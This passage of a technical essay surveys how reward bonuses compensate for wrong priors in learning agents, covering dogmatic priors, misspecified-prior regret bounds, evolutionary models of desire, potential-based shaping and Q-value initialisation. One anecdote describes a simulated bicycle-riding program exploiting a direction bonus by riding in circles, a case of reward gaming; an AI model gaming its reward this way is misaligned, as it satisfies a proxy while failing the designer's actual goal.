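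Some bonuses reflect a designer's quite specific knowledge. In Crafter, a survival game, designers reward an agent the first time it chops wood. In every possible world of the game, the agent needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine diamonds. The designer knows this and the agent doesn't, so the bonus stands in for both the value of learning how to get wood and the value of having it.

### Why not correct the prior directly?

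Lidayan and colleagues change the reward because it is difficult to program knowledge into an untrained deep network. In one of their examples, the designers of a robot that dribbles a ball know that it should stay near the ball. Similarly, in a maze with a visible goal, the designer knows that positions near the goal are better, but the goal is in a different place each time. To build this into an untrained network, she would have to find weights that make it locate the goal, estimate the distance to it and assign higher values to closer positions, whereas she can write the reward bonus as a one-line formula.

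This reason is about convenience, and it applies only to some agents. If an agent keeps an explicit list of possible environments with a probability for each, the designer can change the list as easily as write a bonus, without the risk that the agent gets stuck watching random noise (the "noisy TV" problem). The word "prior" also fits an untrained network only loosely, because the network has starting estimates but usually no stated probabilities over environments.

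A bonus can improve an agent's behaviour even when its prior is right, so the bonus's success doesn't show that the prior was wrong. Many common learning methods choose actions as if the agent's beliefs will never change. Given the right prior of 0.4, such an agent expects ten pulls of the second arm to return 4 and ten pulls of the safe arm to return 5, so it never explores. It needs a bonus because its planning ignores what it could learn, and no one could tell from its behaviour alone that its prior was right.

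Lidayan and colleagues can't compute either part of the value exactly in realistic problems, so their account gives designers principles rather than numbers. Some bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, which limits the damage if the designer has misjudged what the agent lacks, but even these come with no guarantee for an agent that is far from optimal.

### Priors that experience cannot correct

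The pessimistic agent in the ten-pull problem would have explored with more time. Leike and Hutter construct a worse prior, which they call dogmatic. It makes a perfect planner follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy seems to bring any worthwhile reward. In Leike's lecture slides, the policy is to do nothing.

The construction starts with an ordinary prior $\xi$ that gives every computable environment some probability. Leike and Hutter then add one more environment, $\nu$, which behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ gives it zero reward forever, which they call hell. The new prior mixes the two in the proportions

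$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \text{ for } \nu \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \text{ for } \xi.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. While it obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so its observations can't change how sure it is.

If we scale values so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1, disobeying is worth at most 0.0099, because the agent expects no reward from $\nu$. So if it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a more general version in which every environment is paired with a copy that adds a hell, and the prior gives the copy far more weight than the original.

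A dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment some probability, so the reweighting identity applies. If $\xi$ is the right prior, the weight is 1 while the agent obeys. A positive reward after disobedience is impossible in $\nu$, so its weight is $(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 101 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The designer can then completely cancel the dogmatic prior's effect by multiplying every reward that follows disobedience by 101.

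A one-off bonus for disobeying would also work, but it would have to be very large. If the agent expects 0.5 a step from doing nothing and has a discount factor of 0.99, it believes disobeying would lose it 50, so the bonus must be around 50 times the largest reward it can get in a single step. Once the agent has disobeyed, the prior no longer holds it back. Its actions make no difference if hell is real, so it plans entirely for the 1% chance that hell isn't.

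A general-purpose reward for learning, such as one for reducing the agent's own uncertainty, is much less effective. The agent is already 99% sure, so it expects to gain only about 0.08 bits of information from finding out whether hell exists. An exploration bonus computed from a wrong prior reflects the prior's mistakes. BayesExp does eventually check, because the amount of information it requires before exploring falls towards zero over time.

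Leike and Hutter also describe a prior with the opposite problem. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they construct an indifference prior under which nothing the agent observes during that lifetime depends on its actions. Every policy then looks equally good, so even a tiny bonus for an action decides what the agent does. But since the agent sees no consequences of its actions, a designer who used simple bonuses would have to reward each correct action herself.

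These are adversarial constructions that no designer would choose on purpose. Leike and Hutter call the machinery behind the indifference prior unnatural. The constructions still show that giving every environment a positive probability isn't enough to make a planner learn, and that the right bonus can be very large or very small, depending on details of the prior that the designer may not know.

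### The cost of a wrong prior

A changed reward can recover at most the loss caused by the wrong prior. How large that loss can get depends on how far the wrong prior is from the correct one. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. In the ten-pull problem, it is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35.

For an agent that plans perfectly, a short argument gives a limit. Suppose that it acts for $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that the expected score of any policy in any environment lies between 0 and $H$. Using the wrong prior can then change a policy's average score by at most $H$ times the distance between the priors. The agent may overrate the policy it chooses by that much and underrate the best policy by as much again. Its loss is therefore at most

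$$2H \times \mathrm{TV}(P, p).$$

For the ten pulls this gives 7, well above the actual loss of 1.7.

Most agents don't plan perfectly, and their losses can grow faster with time. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied Thompson sampling with a fresh draw from the agent's beliefs before each action. They proved that a wrong prior costs it at most

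$$2H^2 \times \mathrm{TV}(P, p) \times B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two actions. One factor of $H$ is there because every step is another chance for the agent to act differently from one with the right prior. The other is there because a different action early on can affect everything that follows. They also show that the square can't be avoided in general. In problems with many more arms than pulls, there are pairs of priors for which the loss comes within about a factor of four of the bound.

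The bound is informative only if the two priors are close. For the ten pulls it gives 35, although the total reward can't exceed 10. By direct calculation, Thompson sampling earns about 6.40 with the right prior and about 5.35 with the wrong one, a loss of 1.05. The perfect planner earns 5 with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling does better in this problem because it has a 5% chance of trying the second arm on each pull.

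Simchowitz and colleagues extend the result to any method whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times as much as its beliefs do, and the bound grows in proportion to $n$. Thompson sampling has $n = 1$. For a planner that looks two steps ahead in a two-armed problem, using ten random samples at each stage, their formula gives $n = 460$. No such bound covers every method that uses a prior. For example, an algorithm that pulls a particular arm whenever that arm has any chance of being the best will change its behaviour completely when that chance goes from zero to one in a billion.

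A wrong prior can matter even if it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true environment at least a tiny probability. A common reason for not worrying about such a prior is that the agent should end up behaving well given a very long time. That is reasonable for many bandit problems, but the dogmatic prior is a counterexample in more general environments. The agent may also not have enough time to learn. A news site, for example, may get to recommend only a few articles before the reader leaves.

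If the agent faces many short tasks of the same kind, the designer can have it learn the right prior from the early ones instead of changing its reward. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this works for two standard families of priors, and in their simulations an agent that learned its prior nearly matched one given the correct prior. The number of tasks their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the error in the learned prior, so halving that error takes about four times as many tasks.

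## Natural selection as the designer of beliefs and desires

Natural selection also tunes a design over many short tasks, since each lifetime is one test of it. Economists have used this idea to explain people's desires. In their models, the designer's objective is fitness (the expected number of surviving descendants), and the agent's reward is utility (what a person tries to maximise). The no-gain proof implies that people with the right prior and perfect planning would need only a desire for descendants, and would eat and have sex only as means to that end. But people want food and sex for their own sake, and many use contraception.

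Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, trace these extra desires to the difficulty of building accurate beliefs into an animal.

### A taste for the act itself

In their model, an agent chooses once whether to accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. It succeeds, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between situations. The agent sees a noisy signal of each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and uses the same rule $\phi$ to turn each signal into an estimate, even if one signal is much more reliable.

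The agent gets utility $x$ from success, nothing from failure, and $y$ from the act of accepting, whatever happens afterwards. Only the ratio of $y$ to $x$ affects its choices, so we can set $x = 1$. Write $\delta = \phi(s_p) - \phi(s_q)$ for the agent's estimate of what accepting adds to its chance of success, and $\Delta = p - q$ for the true figure. The agent accepts if $y + \delta > 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best $y$ satisfies

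$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0.$$

The agent is indifferent when $\delta = -y$. The formula sets $y$ so that accepting and rejecting are equally good on average in those cases. If accepting were better, a slightly larger $y$ would improve some close decisions. The proof assumes that the average true value never falls as the estimate rises, so small mutations in $y$ can lead step by step to the best $y$.

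If the agent reads its signals correctly, $\Delta$ averages zero whenever $\delta$ is zero, so the best $y$ is zero, in line with the no-gain proof. If it misreads them, $y = 0$ can still be best, but only if its errors cancel in exactly the cases where it is indifferent. Almost any small change to the situation would spoil that coincidence, which is why Samuelson and Swinkels say that utility on outcomes alone is optimal if, and "generically" only if, the agent processes its signals without error.

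In one example, rejecting always succeeds with probability $q = 1/3$, while $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent observes $p$ exactly, but its signal about $q$ is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. It treats both signals as accurate. If the agent has no taste for the act ($y = 0$), $p$ averages 1/2 in the cases where it is indifferent. That is higher than $q$, so the agent rejects too often, and the taste that best corrects this is $y = 1/3$.

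By direct calculation, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with no taste for accepting and 52.5% with the best one. An agent that knew $q$ was 1/3 would succeed 55.6% of the time without any such taste. The best taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to the bad belief. It can't recover more because it adds the same appeal to good options and poor ones.

### Close decisions

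Since only close decisions count, a taste for an act need not reflect the act's value. For example, people who want sex and know that courtship leads to it need no separate desire for courtship. A taste need not even reflect how far the agent misjudges the act's value on average.

Samuelson and Swinkels show this with an agent whose estimates of both options are right on average. Accepting succeeds with probability $p$ and rejecting with probability $q$, and each succeeds a quarter of the time overall. The agent knows $p$ exactly, and $p$ is usually low but sometimes very high. Its estimate of $q$ is noise between 0 and 1/2, so it can be indifferent only when $p$ is below 1/2. In those cases $p$ averages about 0.18, less than the 0.25 from rejecting. The best $y$ is therefore negative, even though the agent's estimates are unbiased.

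Poor information can also make the best taste very strong. Suppose accepting raises the true chance of success by $a + b\delta$ on average, with $a$ and $b$ both positive. The best taste is then $y = a/b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, it is 0.2. If the agent's estimate $\delta$ is much less informative, so that $b = 0.05$, the best taste rises to 2. That is twice the utility of success itself, so the agent accepts no matter what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as a real case. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should hold off for longer.

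They explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose a swamp has poisonous snakes, and each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite. A walker who survives notices nothing. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe and crosses it every day has about a 31% chance of dying within a year. A poisonous mushroom might kill 2 in 1,000 people who try it, but it makes the rest so ill that they stop eating it. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but people who wrongly think the mushroom is safe usually discover their mistake. That may be why many people fear snakes even after hearing that a particular one is harmless, while few fear mushrooms.

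### The steak on the table

An agent can misjudge the same act by different amounts in different circumstances. Hunting conditions changed quickly over evolutionary time, and a hunter could observe them. The value of eating and the risk of famine changed much more slowly, and someone who has seen only years of plenty has little basis for judging them. A hunter's doubts about a dangerous trip therefore deserve more weight than a diner's doubts about a steak that is ready to eat.

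A single fixed taste for steak has to guide both whether people hunt and whether they eat the steak in front of them. If it is strong, people go on reckless hunts, and if it is weak, they pass up food they should eat. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can do better by adding a second utility, $z$, which a person feels only when a steak is present and uneaten.

In their numerical example, rejecting succeeds half the time, but the agent's signal about this is noise between 0 and 1. A hunt succeeds with a probability between 1/8 and 1, and eating a steak at hand succeeds with a probability between 3/8 and 3/4. The agent observes both probabilities exactly. They have the same average, but the hunt's varies more, so the agent gains more from knowing the hunt's. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand. A taste of 1/8 for steak and a penalty of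 1/4 for leaving one uneaten produce both pushes.

Utility then depends on options the person turns down, which a standard utility function rules out. Someone might be happier eating a salad at home than the same salad at a steakhouse, and might avoid the steakhouse even if certain not to order steak. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this internal conflict is a useful result of selection. It still seems to have a drawback, since a person may give something up to avoid a temptation that would not have changed what he ate.

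### Carrots and vitamin A

In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, selection did not correct the bad beliefs that cause these distortions because desires are much easier to search over. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more. If animals that eat more carrots have more descendants, the liking spreads, however complicated the reason carrots help. Building in that reason would also take trial and error, but over vastly more dimensions, because mutations would have to produce a brain that represents vitamin A, its effects on the body, and their effects on reproduction.

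Learning within a lifetime is too slow to supply the missing knowledge of nutrition, because no one eats enough different diets over enough pregnancies to work out which nutrients lead to healthy births. Samuelson and Swinkels also compare nutrition with grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge. A fairly complete description of basic grammar takes a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of nutrition would take thousands.

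The comparison slightly favours desires, because it compares setting one number with installing an entire theory. A mutation could instead install just the belief that carrots are good for survival, without an explanation. In the model, adding 1/3 to the agent's estimate of $p$ has the same effect as setting $y$ to 1/3. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude such a change by requiring one rule for all signals, and they acknowledge that this restriction is critical.

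A bare belief, unlike a liking, would also be open to revision. A person born believing that carrots help could eat them for years, notice no benefit, and reasonably change her mind. For the belief to last, she would also need to inherit a rule for how slowly to revise it, and the right rule differs by subject. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, a few good years are weak evidence about whether famine will return, but a couple of years of changed migration are good evidence about where the animals will be next year.

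### Combining inherited and personal information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show that desires can sometimes make up for missing beliefs completely. Their model has two players, nature and the individual. Nature stands for the long-run result of selection, as if someone had picked the utility function that leads to the most offspring. The individual chooses an action $a$, and fitness $F(a,\sigma)$ depends on both that action and an unknown state of the world $\sigma$.

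Two pieces of information bear on that state. The first, $s$, covers what has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. Selection can fit desires to it. The second, $t$, covers local conditions that the individual observes, such as where the prey is. Rayo and Robson consider four scenarios:

| | Desires can depend on $t$ | Desires cannot depend on $t$ |
|---|---|---|
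| Individual knows $s$ | I: wanting only offspring works, as does wanting the right act in each circumstance | II: wanting only offspring works |
| Individual does not know $s$ | III: wanting the right act in each circumstance works | IV: wanting offspring and having fixed tastes for actions can work |

They reject the first two as unrealistic because people are born without much of the knowledge that matters for fitness. For example, no one is born knowing whose immune system suits her own, although compatible mates apparently smell good. They reject the third because it would make people automatons with a separate instruction for every circumstance and no need to draw inferences. Desires respond to circumstances to some extent, since a cold drink is more pleasant when one is hot, but people also reason about what they see. That leaves the fourth scenario, in which the individual must reason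 from $t$ alone.

For that case they prove that a utility function of the form

$$U = F(a,\sigma) + \alpha(a,s)$$

can make the individual choose the action that is best given both $s$ and $t$. The added term is a reward bonus that depends on the action but not on the hidden state or on what the individual observes.

The theorem assumes that higher values of both $s$ and $t$ make higher states more likely. Fitness must be a smooth function of the action, with diminishing returns, and a higher state must increase the benefit of doing more. If there are several actions, doing more of one must not reduce the benefit of doing more of another. The individual must also interpret $t$ correctly, which is a stronger assumption than Samuelson and Swinkels make.

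With a single action, the bonus is fairly simple to construct. For a given $s$, each action $z$ is the right one at some value of the individual's signal, written $t(z,s)$. At that value, an individual who wanted only offspring and did not know $s$ would usually prefer to do somewhat more or less than $z$. The slope of the bonus cancels this preference:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial z}(z,s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}(z,\sigma)\;\Big|\;t(z,s)\right].$$

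At the right action, the individual then has no reason to do more or less. At a smaller action, $t(z,s)$ is below the signal the individual actually received. Given that signal, the individual expects doing more to bring a larger benefit than the bonus accounts for, and so does more. The reverse holds at larger actions, so only the right action maximises expected utility.

### Storing food for winter

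Rayo and Robson work through a case with quadratic fitness and normally distributed errors. For example, let $\sigma$ be the ideal number of days' food to store for winter, and let fitness be $-(a-\sigma)^2$, where $a$ is the number of days' food stored. An error of two days then reduces fitness four times as much as an error of one. The inherited information $s$ gives an estimate of 10 days with an error variance of 1, and the individual's own signal $t$ gives an estimate of 6 days with an error variance of 3. The errors are independent, and there is no other information.

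The best estimate weights each signal by the inverse of its variance. The weight on inherited information is

$$\lambda = \frac{1/1}{1/1 + 1/3} = 0.75,$$

so the best amount to store is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 6 = 9$ days. An individual who wanted only offspring and knew only $t$ would store 6. The utility function that corrects this is

$$U = -(a-\sigma)^2 - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(a-s)^2 = -(a-\sigma)^2 - 3(a-10)^2.$$

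The individual still expects $\sigma$ to be 6, so apart from a constant she maximises $-(a-6)^2 - 3(a-10)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 9$. She dislikes storing any amount other than 10 days' worth, but she doesn't know that 10 days was right for her ancestors.

The factor of 3 is the ratio of the two variances, so the taste gets stronger as her own information gets worse. In the latest version of their paper, revised in 2014, Rayo and Robson (2013) use this idea to argue that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of the thing's significance, and is not proportional to the thing's contribution to fitness, as is commonly thought. In the earlier version, they give the example of hikers crossing Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Hikers often have good reason to cross a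 river and must judge for themselves whether it is safe, but they rarely have good reason to approach a bear.

The model also gives a reason to imitate. Suppose a second person sees the first person store 9 days' food, and her own independent signal also indicates 6 days. Given all this information, her best choice is 8.4 days. She can reach it with a desire for offspring and a suitable dislike of differing from her neighbour, without an inherited taste for 10 days, because her neighbour's choice already reflects the inherited information. The weight on the neighbour's choice rises as the inherited information becomes more precise. Rayo and Robson use this to explain why monkeys that see another monkey's fear learn to fear snakes much more readily than they learn to fear flowers.

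Outside the theorem's assumptions, a suitable utility function may not exist. In the general continuous case, giving every action the right expected value means solving an integral equation that may have no solution. Rayo and Robson reply that a version with finitely many states and signals would be just as reasonable, and that it almost always has a solution if there are no more signals than states. The utility function also doesn't have to give every action the right value, as long as the individual picks the best action.

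The reweighting from the previous section is another solution if the errors in $s$ and $t$ are independent given the state. Multiplying fitness by the probability of $s$ in each state then produces the right choices, even without diminishing returns. But this would make the value of a child depend on a state that the parent may never observe, a problem that a taste for an action avoids.

The theorem shows that desires can substitute for beliefs, but not that they work better. Rayo and Robson accept that the other scenarios would produce equally good choices, and that the use of desires may be a harmless accident of evolutionary history.

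### Many meals, few children

Another reason for wanting food itself is that the number of children a person has provides too little feedback to learn much from. Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that someone who judged her choices by the number of children they led to would often be misled by chance.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simple example. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual tries each option once and commits to the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie. She ends up with the worse option a third of the time. To reduce that to about 1%, she would need roughly 22 trials of each, by which time she would have about 66 children. An individual born with a preference for A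 chooses A from the start and averages 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the learner after her single trial of each.

Animals learn much better from food. In an experiment that Robson describes, Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor let great tits choose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum.

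Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, models choice as a bandit problem with two arms and a large number of pulls. Each pull gives a rate of consumption, which leads to a certain rate of offspring. The individual inherits a utility function that converts consumption into offspring, so the experience of many ancestors replaces her own small sample, and she has to learn only which arm provides more. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb using this utility function is optimal, even though it involves no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every possible pair of arms must choose as if it had this utility function.

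Waiting to see how a choice affects fitness is also impractical. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* notes that fitness plays out over more than a lifetime, so no individual can use it as feedback. A utility function is also compact. With 100 possible meals, there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, but an animal can make all of these choices with only 100 utilities and a rule for picking the larger.

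These arguments show why a utility function for food would be useful, but not whether human minds work this way. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson overlooks several relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of behaviour.

### Fixes that get in the way

All these models assume that selection finds the best available design. Ely (2011) argues in *Kludged* that it may instead accumulate kludges, small changes that compensate for a flaw without removing it. In his model, behaviour can stay suboptimal forever even if arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring. According to an earlier draft quoted by Van den Akker (2021), an organism has a positive chance of never becoming efficient if each gene mutates with a probability below 1/6 and the organism sometimes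 becomes more complex.

A taste that makes up for a bad belief may well be a kludge. For example, the agent with a noisy belief about rejecting and a taste of 1/3 for accepting succeeds 52.5% of the time. If a mutation corrected the belief but left the taste alone, the agent would accept every option, and its success rate would fall to 50%. It would reach 55.6% only if it also lost the taste. Selection would therefore tend to eliminate the better belief if it arrived all at once.

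Smaller steps can avoid the trap in this example. If a mutation moved the belief only a tenth of the way from the noisy signal to the truth, success would rise to 52.7% with the old taste in place, and the taste could then weaken. How often real brains allow such small steps is unknown. Kludges are also hard to identify from behaviour alone because, as *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* points out, an apparent flaw may be an adaptation to a recurring problem or a side effect of an improvement elsewhere. The steak that spoils a salad could have either of these explanations, or it could be a kludge.

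### Desires that outlive their environment

Even a perfectly tuned desire can become harmful when circumstances change. In the food-storage example, suppose that modern forecasts reduce the variance of the individual's own signal from 3 to 0.1, and that she knows how reliable they are. The inherited information is as good as before. The average loss of fitness is then:

| What the individual inherits | Old signal | Modern signal |
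|---|---|---|
| Desire for offspring only | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Desire for offspring plus the taste | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Desire for offspring plus $s$ as a belief | 0.75 | 0.09 |

With the old signal, an inherited taste works as well as an inherited belief. With the modern signal, the taste is worse than no inherited guidance, because it still makes her give the ancestral advice three times the weight of her own information. If she had inherited the same advice as a belief, she would automatically give it less weight.

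Rayo and Robson acknowledge that their mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, and mention contraception in particular. People with a strong desire for sex and a weaker one for children once had many children anyway, but contraception lets them have sex without having children. The 2014 revision applies the model to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell.

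Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to ask why a desire evolved before deciding whether to follow it. An urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter made sense when winters brought famine, but a person with a reliable food supply can reasonably resist it. They would give more weight to a pregnant woman's distaste for certain foods. Researchers have only recently found that some of those foods contain toxins that can cross the placenta, so for most of history women were right to follow the distaste even though they didn't know the reason for it.

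## Starting value estimates and reward bonuses

A reward built into an agent stays the same however much the agent learns. If a designer puts her knowledge in the agent's starting value estimates instead, experience gradually overwrites it. For one family of reward bonuses, though, a simple learner acts the same way whether it receives the bonus or starts with its value estimates raised by a matching amount.

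### Potential-based shaping

The simple learner is tabular Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. This number estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. When the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

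The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, calculated from the reward received and the highest estimate for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random to explore.

If rewards are rare, most value estimates stay where they started for a long time, so designers often add bonuses for progress. These bonuses can backfire. Sorg recalls a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for riding in the right direction. Riding in the wrong direction had no penalty, so the program rode in circles.

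Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, she adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. This is potential-based shaping. Over a life without end, the discounted bonuses add up to

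$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[ \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (The potentials must be bounded, so that discounting shrinks the last one to nothing.) The agent can't change the state it starts in. The bonuses therefore shift the total for every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even if the potential is badly wrong. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

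When a life does end, the last potential remains in the sum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires every final state to have a potential of zero. The ten-pull problem shows why. A one-off bonus of 0.3 for first trying the second arm is the same as a potential that rises from 0 to 0.3 when the agent tries it. The pessimistic agent explored only because it could keep this bonus. With a final potential of zero, it would lose the 0.3 on its last pull. A perfect planner would foresee that and stay on the safe arm.

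So a potential-based bonus that meets this condition can't correct a perfect planner's wrong prior. It can only help agents that learn or plan imperfectly.

### Wiewiora's equivalence

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compares two Q-learners. In the simplest case, the shaped learner starts with zeros in its table and receives the bonus $F$. The unshaped learner receives no bonus, but its entries for each state $s$ start at $\Phi(s)$. If we write $Q$ for the shaped learner's table and $Q'$ for the other, the claim is that after any shared sequence of experiences

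$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

for every state and action. This is true at the start. Suppose that it is true before some update. The unshaped learner's error is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
& r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a) \\
&= r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[ Q(s',a') + \Phi(s') \big] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) \\
&= r + \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).
\end{aligned}
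$$

We can move $\Phi(s')$ outside the maximum because it is the same for every action. The last line is the shaped learner's error, so both learners change their entries by the same amount. The gap between the tables is therefore still $\Phi(s)$ after the update and, by induction, after every later update.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and both learners move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, for no reward. The shaped learner gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and raises its entry from 0 to 1.25. The unshaped learner's discounted estimate for the next state is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it raises its entry from 2 to 3.25, and the entries still differ by 2.

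This gap doesn't affect behaviour if the learners choose actions by comparing the entries for the current state, because the gap between the two learners is the same for each of those entries. Given the same past, both learners are therefore equally likely to take any particular action next. Applying this at each step shows that any full sequence of states, actions and rewards is equally likely for both.

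The proof assumes that values are stored in a table, so the agent can change one entry without changing the others, and that both learners use the same learning rate. It also assumes that the rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between entries. Wiewiora points out that nearly all the usual rules qualify, including always taking the best action, or taking it except when a random action is chosen with probability $\varepsilon$. A rule that chose actions with probability proportional to their entries would not qualify. With entries of 1 and 2, it would take the second action two thirds of the time, but with 11 and 12, only about 52% of the time.

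When an environment has a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values instead of changing the reward, because it is simpler. The equivalence also means that a badly chosen shaping potential slows learning, as badly chosen starting values do.

Starting values matter even when the potential is perfect. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential. In a deterministic world, the reward and bonus for a best action then add up to zero, and for any other action they add up to less. If all value estimates start at zero, a best action that the agent has tried still ties with actions it hasn't, so the agent may keep testing the others. If they start slightly below zero, the best action moves ahead as soon as the agent tries it. The paper adjusts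 the potential instead, because starting values aren't always easy to change. Lowering every potential by $k$ adds $(1-\gamma)k$ to every bonus, which has the same effect as lowering every starting value by $k$.

### Subtracting a constant from every reward

If every state has the same potential $c$, the bonus is the same at every step:

$$F = \gamma c - c = -(1-\gamma)c.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant potential of 5, the shaping reward is −0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward therefore has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting all its estimates 5 higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) derives the same relation and uses it to justify a reward shift that adapts to the problem.

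High starting values make an agent explore. Each action it tries turns out worse than expected, so the estimate for that action falls and the agent favors untried actions, whose estimates are still high. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that if the estimates start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the growth is only polynomial.

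The constant shift can change the best policy if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the agent can quit at any time with a reward of 0 or walk 100 steps to a reward of 1, which has a discounted value of about 0.37 at the start. If the designer subtracts 0.05 from every reward, the walk also accumulates discounted penalties of about 3.2, so quitting becomes the best policy. Raising the agent's starting value estimates by 5 instead would leave walking as the best policy. To get the same result by changing the reward, the designer would also have to penalize the agent by 5 for ending the episode, as a final potential of zero requires.

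### Fish or bait

Sorg compared adding a constant to the reward with choosing the reward freely, in a world of worms and fish where worms serve as bait. The agent uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, starts all its value estimates at zero, and takes a random action one time in ten.

For each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, Sorg ran two searches. The first allowed any reward between −1 and 1 in each of three conditions: having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and having eaten neither. The second kept the designer's values and added the same constant $c$ to all three. Adding $c$ has the same effect as lowering every starting estimate by $100c$, so the second search was equivalent to finding the best single starting value.

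The freely chosen reward did better than the best constant at every lifetime, though only slightly better at short ones. With it, the agent switched from worms to fish at a lifetime of 26,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for the best constant. Both agents fished at longer lifetimes, but the agent with the freely chosen reward still scored about 450 higher on the designer's measure, equal to the value of 450 fish.

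An agent on its way to the pond can eat its worm at any step for an immediate reward. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward removes this temptation by strongly penalising worms and strongly rewarding fish. An agent with this reward learned to fish in about 12,000 steps. The best constant has a similar but much weaker effect. At lifetimes of around 40,000 steps, it changes the reward for worms from slightly positive to slightly negative, which makes an agent whose estimates start at zero less likely to go back to them. When Sorg made random actions more frequent, the agent ate its worm by accident more often, and the best reward favoured fishing only at longer lifetimes.

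This is a strong result against a uniform starting value, but it doesn't show that rewards beat starting values in general. A designer could set a different starting value for each state. If she used the true values under the best policy, the agent would have to try each wrong action at most once in each state before ranking it below the best one. But she would have to know how to fish to work out the values for up to 216 combinations of location, hunger and whether the agent is carrying a worm, while the search over rewards had to find only three numbers.

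### Why starting values fade

Each time a Q-learner updates an entry, it multiplies the weight of the old estimate by $1-\alpha$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value has less than 10% of the weight after 22 updates. Its influence lasts longer than this suggests, because each new estimate draws on the estimate for the next state, which may have started with the same error. Suppose a state has one action, which leads straight back to it. An error in the starting value then shrinks at each step by the factor

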